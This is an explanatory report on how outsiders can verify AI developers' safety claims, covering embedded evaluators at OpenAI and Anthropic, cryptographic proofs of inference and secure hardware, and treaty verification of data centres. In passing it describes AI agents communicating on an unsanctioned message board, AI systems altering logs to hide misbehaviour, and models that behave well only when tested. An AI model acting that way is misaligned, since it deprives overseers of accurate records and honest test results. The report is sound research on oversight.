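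thezvi is pleased that OpenAI did this at all, with credible partners and nobody forcing it, but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's. OpenAI calls them a first phase. Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. If that assessment brings employee-like access, the complaint will have been about a few months' delay.

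### Approved contacts and attested facts

Several critics worry most about the restrictions on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read staff messages on Slack. She argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Her argument is strongest for claims about the company's conduct. An evaluator can run experiments to find out whether a model can deceive people. But if the question is whether managers ignored a warning, the best evidence may be a message sent at the time, or an employee who remembers sending it. The evaluator may not know whom to ask until another employee tells her. An approved list can leave out the right person even if nobody intended it to, because the company has to guess in advance who will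 matter.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but an employee who wants to raise a concern discreetly is worse off, because the assessor has to inform OpenAI before the two of them can discuss anything of substance. METR's proposal for developers, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, included private interviews with staff.

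Apollo is also restricted in how it can use what employees say. For example, an engineer might tell an Apollo researcher that OpenAI cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested that it was true or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

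This rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and accountants also want more than the word of a company's staff. But accountants look for confirmation outside the company, whereas this rule lets the company under assessment decide whether to confirm a statement about itself. The rule matters least when there are good logs. If the only evidence is what several people remember, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report, and readers will learn only that it declined to attest to something.

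The restriction on internal models may be more important. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can read the model's raw reasoning, but its agreement prevents it from publishing any results about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce's pilot about internal use, which was one of the reasons for embedding evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and the committee may well act on the findings, but a rival that distrusts OpenAI has little reason to be reassured by a committee of OpenAI's foundation.

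### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's most ambitious work inside a developer so far is probably its study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research leaves less time to notice and fix dangers in each new model. If AI systems do more and more of the research, each new model could also speed up the development of the next. Outsiders cannot measure the speedup well because most of the relevant models and data are inside the companies.

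METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The project began before the embedded programme and had its own terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

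The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for doubts about the method as well as noise in the scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of these doubts. The index covers work that is easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included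 models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Its guess, which it regards as very uncertain, was that AI accounted for around 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

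Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, averaging around a 12-fold increase in their productivity from the most capable internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because individual gains need not speed up the company by the same amount. For example, suppose half of the time needed to develop a model is spent waiting for training runs, which no assistant can shorten. If staff did the other half 12 times as fast, the project would still take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, a speed-up of less than two times.

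METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence of any that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

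An evaluator's right to disclose redactions works best when there are few of them. If a company cuts one paragraph from a hundred pages and the evaluator objects, readers can reasonably suspect that the company is hiding something in that paragraph. If the company removes most of the important evidence as commercially sensitive, readers learn from the evaluator's notice that the report is incomplete, but they can't tell whether an embarrassing fact was removed along with the trade secrets.

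The redactions removed much of the support for some conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has METR's tentative view but can't examine the reasons for it. METR reported that much of the unredacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. It would be useful for other experts to interpret this evidence themselves, but the redactions prevent them from doing so.

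Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but it covers nearly all the evidence on this question, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

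The October agreement may not have led to a fuller report. Anthropic can now require cuts only in narrow categories, which is an improvement on a right to redact anything non-public. But Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details about training and computing power as trade secrets, and a study of acceleration needs those details.

### What a reader who trusts neither party can conclude

A rival developer might suspect Anthropic of managing the evidence and METR of being too friendly with the company. It could not simply correct the figure upwards or downwards, because it is unclear which way either would want to bend the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. Its chief executive was also calling for a slowdown, and a high figure could have consequences under its safety policy. After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra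 of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The rival can check part of the measurement, because anyone can test released models and follow their scores over time. thezvi thinks one could argue from those scores alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old rate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had already given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rival has to rely on scores that Anthropic supplied for those newer models. If Anthropic later releases them, outsiders can test whether the scores were roughly right, provided they know which model is which and Anthropic has not trained it further in the meantime.

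The rival can also look at how METR behaves when it disagrees with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it found a problem with the August version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

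The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well below two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No test of a model could have revealed this, because the problem lay in the difference between the public report and a document that outsiders could not see. This case is some of the best evidence so far that inside access is useful. It also counts against the suspicion that METR repeats whatever the company wants, though a very suspicious rival could reply that a friendly evaluator would criticise small things and keep quiet about large ones.

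Without trusting anybody, the rival can also use McCandlish's public statement that many of METR's conclusions match his own. Because of that statement, Anthropic would now find it awkward to tell a regulator that AI barely affects the speed of its research.

This evidence should be enough for the rival to accept that Anthropic's progress on the kind of work that tests measure has become faster. Even the lowest of METR's alternative results, 1.1, is above 1. "Twice as fast" is plausible but depends on the unreleased models. The 80 per cent share and the absence of bottlenecks rest on METR's judgement of evidence that the rival cannot see, so the rival has no good reason to plan around either. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

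### Six days at OpenAI

Evaluators with more access also have more to read. OpenAI at first gave the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two of them from METR, only two days on site, but they eventually had six. According to METR's August report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

To read 70,000 items in six days, three people would each have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, or about eight a minute for eight hours. That would have left no time to review the agents' reasoning and actions or to conduct interviews.

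This is why they relied so heavily on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often missed key details and was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also admitted that he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, which was the subject of the investigation.

Investigators can partly check such work by sampling. Suppose AI agents sort the messages and set 60,000 aside as irrelevant, and the investigators then read 300 of those at random and agree with every decision. By the arithmetic of the previous section, they could be 95 per cent confident that the agents were wrong about less than about 1 per cent of the 60,000. That could still leave up to about 600 relevant messages unread, and an inquiry into who noticed what, and when, may depend on one of them.

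Even with complete access to the logs, an embedded evaluator may still have to ask whether an AI agent has altered them. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and said developers should therefore protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as any security system.

The later arrangements provide more time. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 working weeks of staff time, against fewer than four for the Hugging Face investigation, and Apollo's six people have four months. But Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Krell replied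 that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow a process developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their effort keeping up with the company's documents.

Evaluators inside an AI company probably cannot cover the whole company. They could still do useful work by investigating a few important claims thoroughly, but they need control over the scope to do that. METR's broad remit at Anthropic allows it to spend its limited time where it sees a problem. Transluce has a narrower task and must ask OpenAI for anything beyond it, although it has promised to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

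### Secrets that are also evidence

The companies defend all these limits mainly by arguing that evaluators could leak valuable information. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. Anthropic's redactions are an example, because a description of how AI speeds up the company's research would help an evaluator judge the danger but also help a competitor catch up.

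Evaluators can also be targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Every additional organisation that holds a secret gives thieves another place to steal it from, but these incidents are a weak argument for keeping evaluators out, since leading AI companies have lost research secrets themselves.

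The agreements include several measures to limit the risk of leaks. OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a workspace on its own premises. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works apart from its METR colleagues, and even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. These measures hide nothing from the evaluator, which makes them easier to defend than a list of approved contacts. They are less effective against leaks from memory, and because METR is due to work inside both companies, its staff could carry what they remember from one to the other.

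## Checks by cryptography and secure hardware

An evaluator who works inside a company may leak its secrets, and readers have to trust her account of what she saw. Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce both problems, but only for claims about computation, such as the claim that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous biology requests. The developer will not share the model's weights, and the auditor will not share her questions, because the developer could train the model to refuse exactly those.

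Both sides start by committing to their files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint, often 64 characters long. If one weight changes, the whole fingerprint changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the file. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights and the auditor publishes the fingerprint of her test set, so neither can later swap files unnoticed. If the questions are easy to guess, the auditor adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that the developer can't confirm its guesses by hashing them and looking for a match.

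A developer who runs the test could lie about the result, and an auditor cannot run it without a copy of the model. One solution is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. When the sealed area starts up, the chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders who check the signature learn which program is running and that a genuine chip is running it.

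*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this arrangement. The sealed area starts from a published program and creates a fresh encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the chip's signature and confirm that the program is the one they reviewed. The developer then encrypts the model's weights, and the auditor encrypts her questions and scoring code, so that only the sealed area can read them. The program computes a fingerprint (hash) of each file, gives the model the questions and counts the refusals. It releases only the total and a signed statement that links the total to the fingerprints of the model, the scoring code and the test set. The statement goes into a public log, where anyone can compare the fingerprints with those published beforehand.

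The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. Running the model in the sealed area cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the seal and $0.12 on the GPU. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, while using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU raised it about 22-fold.

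If the 1,000 requests and replies totaled 200,000 tokens, the sealed test would take about 30 hours and cost about $12, which is negligible for a safety test. Serving millions of customers this way would be far too slow, but Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with sealed areas could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Model size is a harder limit. The prototype needed a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU. A separate sealed run can show that the compressed copy came from the uncompressed model, but not that the two behave alike. In 2025, a sealed area could not span multiple GPUs, and the largest models need many.

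### A proof instead of a sealed processor

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer runs the test on any computer and attaches a mathematical proof that the answers came from the committed model.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the result of such a multiplication can be checked without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Computing A × B in the usual way takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 300 million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

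Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this trick. The checker needs only a commitment to the tables. A hash of the developer's commitments determines the random numbers, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer also adds random masks that hide everything about the weights except what it wants to prove.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results, using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that are quick to check. The developer publishes the model's answers, the fingerprint of its weights and a proof for each answer. The largest language model in the paper had only 250,000 parameters, and it needed a separate proof for each token. At the speed the paper reports, one machine would take more than 17 years to prove the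 200,000 tokens of the refusal test.

Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the proof system zkLLM for comparison, which handles a model with seven billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that proves a whole reply, including the random choices used to generate it. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The four systems ran on different machines, so the comparison is rough.

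| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

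FlashProve is fast enough to make the refusal test feasible. If each request and its reply fit into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could make the 1,000 proofs in about 2.6 hours, and the auditor's computer could check them in about 4.7 hours. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so a developer could use it for a test but would struggle to use it for every reply it sells.

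Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026, says it can prove 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot yet verify the claim.

Whoever makes a proof needs both the weights and the questions, so the developer sees the auditor's test and can train the next model on it. Sealed processors avoid this problem, but with proofs the auditor would need fresh questions each time. South and colleagues can keep the answers from the public by wrapping the individual proofs in a further proof that reveals only the score, but this requires more computation.

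Some proofs, including Solberg's, do not hide the model's weights. He estimates that a closed model would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the current version of his method for models whose weights are already public.

Spot checks are far faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, and the customer checks only those along a sampled path through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. However, the check covers only a sample of the calculation and reveals the weights along the path to the customer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography, and spot checks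 or sealed processors for services that handle many requests.

### Is the model on sale the one that passed?

A certified score does not help customers if the developer sells them a different model. Sealed processors let customers check the model they are using against the public log. The developer loads the model into a sealed area, which computes the model's hash and does not start if it differs from the hash in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer can therefore show a regulator which certified model gave it.

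A customer can challenge the developer to prove that it computed a reply as claimed. In the version South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the developer answers at once, keeps a record of the calculation and produces a proof later if someone asks for it. Each proof covers only one reply, but a developer that cannot predict the challenges risks being caught whenever it substitutes a cheaper model.

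An honest developer may still fail the challenge. Computers round numbers after each step, and the result depends slightly on the order of the steps, which can change with the number of other requests the chip is handling. The same model may therefore choose a different next word for the same prompt, after which the rest of the reply diverges. Proofs need an exact calculation, so FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred words, and that none matched at every position.

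Solberg proposes selling the whole-number version itself. On one standard text, his version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. The damage may be small in practice, since his versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard exams. But an auditor who had tested the original would have to repeat the safety tests on the whole-number version, because a model can stop refusing some requests even when its exam scores don't fall.

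In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a method of verification that leaves the product unchanged. The developer commits to the weights it uses, along with the hidden instructions, number formats and rules for choosing words. It then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within a rounding error. Song, an independent researcher, has so far tested the system mainly on small models, and part of the proof that it protects secret information is unfinished.

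By default, Song's system lets a developer replace just under half of the words in every reply. He chose this 50 per cent threshold to catch developers who save money by running a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, since that would make nearly the whole calculation wrong. The threshold does little to verify the refusal claim, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Lowering it to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

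Song's wider commitment helps against configuration drift, which a fingerprint of the weights alone would not reveal. To rule out this drift, the developer has to commit to everything that affects the answer, including the filters and the rules for choosing which model a customer gets.

### Proving how a model was trained

A developer may also want to prove something about a model's training, for example that the data included no papers on enhancing pathogens. In ZkAudit, the system presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer first publishes fingerprints of the training data and the finished weights, with a proof that honest training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer from the data and the weights, and the developer proves the answer is correct without revealing the data or the weights.

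If the auditor's program counts documents that mention certain pathogens, it will miss a document that describes one without naming it. ZkAudit also does not protect against poisoned data, meaning material planted to make the model misbehave. The developer may have trained the model exactly as it said, but on data that somebody else had tampered with.

The main obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls training orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer, partly because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the previous ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took roughly two minutes per billion parameters, and proving the work for a 512-token challenge took 130.6 seconds for the largest model. Large models train on trillions of tokens,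 so a proof of a whole training run is still a long way off, but such a challenge could serve as a spot check.

### Missing models and bad tests

Cryptography and secure hardware can firmly establish authenticity. If a cryptographic commitment covers the whole product, an outside party can confirm that a score belongs to that product without trusting the developer.

These checks help less with completeness. In the sealed test, the auditor has to supply her encrypted questions for every run, so the developer cannot secretly take the test five times and report the best result. But the developer could still train ten versions of the model, test them on its own questions and submit only the most cautious. The other versions need not appear in the log, and someone would have to account for all the developer's computing power to find them.

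A proof does not make a test more valid. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secrecy makes validity harder to judge, because outsiders see only the test set's hash and cannot tell whether the questions were hard. The auditor could show the questions to a second auditor, who could hash the file to confirm that it was the one used. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could also do so inside a sealed processor, and the signed result would be an authentic record of that behaviour.

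### Checking data centres between rival states

Accounting for all computing power is mostly a concern in treaty research, since a state that agrees to limit its AI will want to know that its rivals have no secret training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

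Suppose two states agree that no large model may go on sale until it has passed a weapons test. Each must check that the models the other declares came from the declared data, code and computing power, and that they passed the test. It must also check that the other has no hidden data centres and did no undeclared work in its known ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate ways to gather evidence on these points, so that if one fails, the others can still work.

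| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
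| Physical sensors | Power meters help estimate the total computing, and trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | The technique has unsolved problems and probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
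| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Power meters might make completeness measurable. Suppose the meters show that 10,000 chips worked all month, but the declared training run should have needed only 7,000. The state would have to explain what the other 3,000 were doing. It could claim that its training run was inefficient, so inspectors need to know how much computing such a run should take. Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved research problem. They also lack reliable ways to detect data and code that a state has designed to fool a partial rerun.

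Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. The chips, taps and sensors could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attacks. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. Even if the verification works, they write, a separate analysis has to show that the rule reduces the danger. For example, states could correctly verify that a model scored below a limit that was useless.

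Harack, Trager and colleagues sound more confident in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study also from 2025. They judge that states could not yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even then, because states will not let rivals look inside their weapons and the technical problems are harder.

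Under one plan, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides have inspected and that can process secret data without revealing it. The plan is meant to work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

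Despite their difference in tone, both studies consider the technical checks unready, and neither sees a fundamental barrier. The two teams are not independent, however, because Miles Brundage, the lead author of the AI Assurance Levels proposal, co-authored both studies.

### Designs from 2026

FlashProve is a step towards one part of these plans. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs could show that a declared reply came from an approved model, but they cannot reveal an undeclared training run.

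One design from 2026 assumes that rival states will never agree on a chip they both trust, so each side uses its own. At a data centre that answers users' requests, a glass splitter with no electronics copies the light in the outgoing cable to the verifier's device. The device hashes every reply and may send out only the hashes. The data centre's operator computes the same hashes to check that the device sends nothing else. Later, the verifier picks some replies at random, and the operator brings the matching prompts and weights to a closed room on the site. Both sides' computers rerun the calculation there and compare the resulting hash with the one on record. Only a verdict leaves the room.

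If 300 such checks found no violation, the rule of thumb for clean tests would put forbidden replies at no more than about 1 per cent of the traffic. The scheme depends on reruns that match exactly, so the rounding problem applies here too. It also covers only external traffic, and a training run may send nothing out for weeks. Rerunning part of a training run might require the operator to hand over the whole data centre.

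Newer training methods might make verification easier, because they let separate groups of chips work alone for long stretches, and inspectors could rerun the work of a single group. But the same methods would also make it easier to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites.

These checks are all at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks engineers and experts on international policy to point out its mistakes.

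### The trust that remains

Relying on a sealed processor means trusting the manufacturer's master keys and the software built into the chip, as Song points out. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplied the secure hardware and ran the data centre. The parties could repeat the test on chips from several makers and let each reader decide which signature to trust. But the weights would then sit in several sealed areas, and a flaw in any one area could leak the weights.

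Researchers with physical access have defeated some secure hardware. The developer or its cloud supplier normally holds the machines, so the party with the strongest motive to cheat may also have the best opportunity. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident cases help, but the reader then has to trust the people who run these safeguards.

The reader of a zero-knowledge proof relies on the mathematics and on the program that checks the proof, so nobody has to guard the computer to keep the developer honest. FlashProve uses Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments line by line, to prove that its protocol is sound. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the research paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. This is slow, but hostile parties can do it independently because the code is public.

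The auditor's test set is harder to verify, because neither a chip nor a proof can show that she chose her questions well or that the developer did not influence her choice. An insurer may accept her reputation and Amazon's chips, particularly if it already keeps its own records on Amazon's servers. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would probably accept neither, and would want to bring both the computer and the questions.

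## How clearing houses let distrustful traders deal, and what AI developers could copy

Banks that distrust each other still trade every day because a clearing house stands between them. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each trader only has to trust the clearing house to pay. AI developers have a similar trust problem with safety promises. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models in 2026, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

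### What happens to a single trade

Suppose a refiner agrees in December to sell a sweet maker 1,000 tons of sugar in March at $500 a ton. If the market price falls to $400, the sweet maker could save $100,000 by breaking its word and buying elsewhere. If the price rises, the refiner is similarly tempted to sell to someone else. Either company might also go bankrupt before March.

A clearing house replaces this contract with two new ones, a step lawyers call novation. It buys the sugar from the refiner and sells it to the sweet maker at the same price. As long as both sides pay, price changes don't affect the clearing house, because it gains on one contract what it loses on the other. Only members deal with the clearing house directly. Everyone else trades through a member, usually a bank or a broker, which has to pay if its client does not.

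The clearing house also stops debts from building up. At the end of each day it values the contract at the market price. If March sugar has fallen to $480, the sweet maker has lost $20,000 and must pay it straight away to the clearing house, which passes it to the refiner. Traders call these payments variation margin.

Both companies also put down a deposit at the start, called the initial margin, of perhaps $50,000 each. If a trader fails, the deposit covers price changes between its last payment and the moment the clearing house gets rid of its contract. Suppose the sweet maker fails after paying for the fall to $480, and the clearing house takes two days to find another buyer, at $440. The clearing house loses $40,000, which the deposit covers. At $420 it would lose $60,000, and the last $10,000 would have to come from somewhere else.

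The clearing house's rules set out in advance the order in which money is used to cover a defaulter's losses, known as the "default waterfall". The clearing house first uses the defaulter's margin, then the defaulter's share of the default fund, a pool to which all members contribute. Next it usually pays some of its own money, and after that it uses the other members' shares. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Skin in the Game* (2015) explains that clearing houses generally make the pool large enough to cover the default of their biggest member in "extreme but plausible" conditions, or of the two biggest if the clearing house matters to several countries. If the pool runs out, many clearing houses can demand more from the surviving members or pay winning traders less than they have gained. As a last resort, some can cancel contracts.

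Members may have to pay for the clearing house's mistakes, so they have a reason to care how strict it is with other members.

### Netting, and when it gets worse

A clearing house also reduces the amount at risk by offsetting debts against each other. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $90 and C owes A $80. Without a clearing house, the three debts add up to $270. If A fails, B is short $100 and may be unable to pay C.

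With a clearing house, each trader has a single balance. A owes $100 and is owed $80, so A pays $20. B owes $90 and is owed $100, so B receives $10. C owes $80 and is owed $90, so C also receives $10. One payment of $20 from A replaces $270 of debts, and if A fails, the clearing house has to cover only $20.

But a clearing house can net only the contracts that go through it. Suppose bank X owes bank Y $100 million on interest rate contracts, while Y owes X $100 million on credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure. The debts cancel and neither bank has anything at risk. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, Y owes the clearing house $100 million and X still owes Y $100 million. If X fails, Y must still pay the clearing house in full but may recover little of what X owes it.

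Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, showed that in plausible cases, adding a clearing house for one class of contract raises the average exposure to default. They also found that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves traders more exposed than clearing them all in one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 12 dealers each trade four equally risky and unrelated kinds of contract with all the others. Unrelated gains and losses partly cancel, so the typical size of a sum of n of them grows with √n. Without a clearing house, a dealer nets four kinds of contract with each of 11 counterparties, and its exposure is proportional to 11 × √4 = 22. If one kind moves to a clearing house, the dealer nets three kinds with each counterparty and the fourth across all 11, so its exposure rises slightly, to 11 × √3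 + √11, or about 22.4. If the dealers traded only three kinds, clearing one would reduce exposure from 19.1 to 18.9. With 30 dealers and four kinds, exposure would fall from 58 to 55.6. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, which extends Duffie and Zhu's work to more general networks, also finds that clearing raises exposure when a few dealers trade many kinds of contract.

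### Lehman and the Norwegian electricity trader

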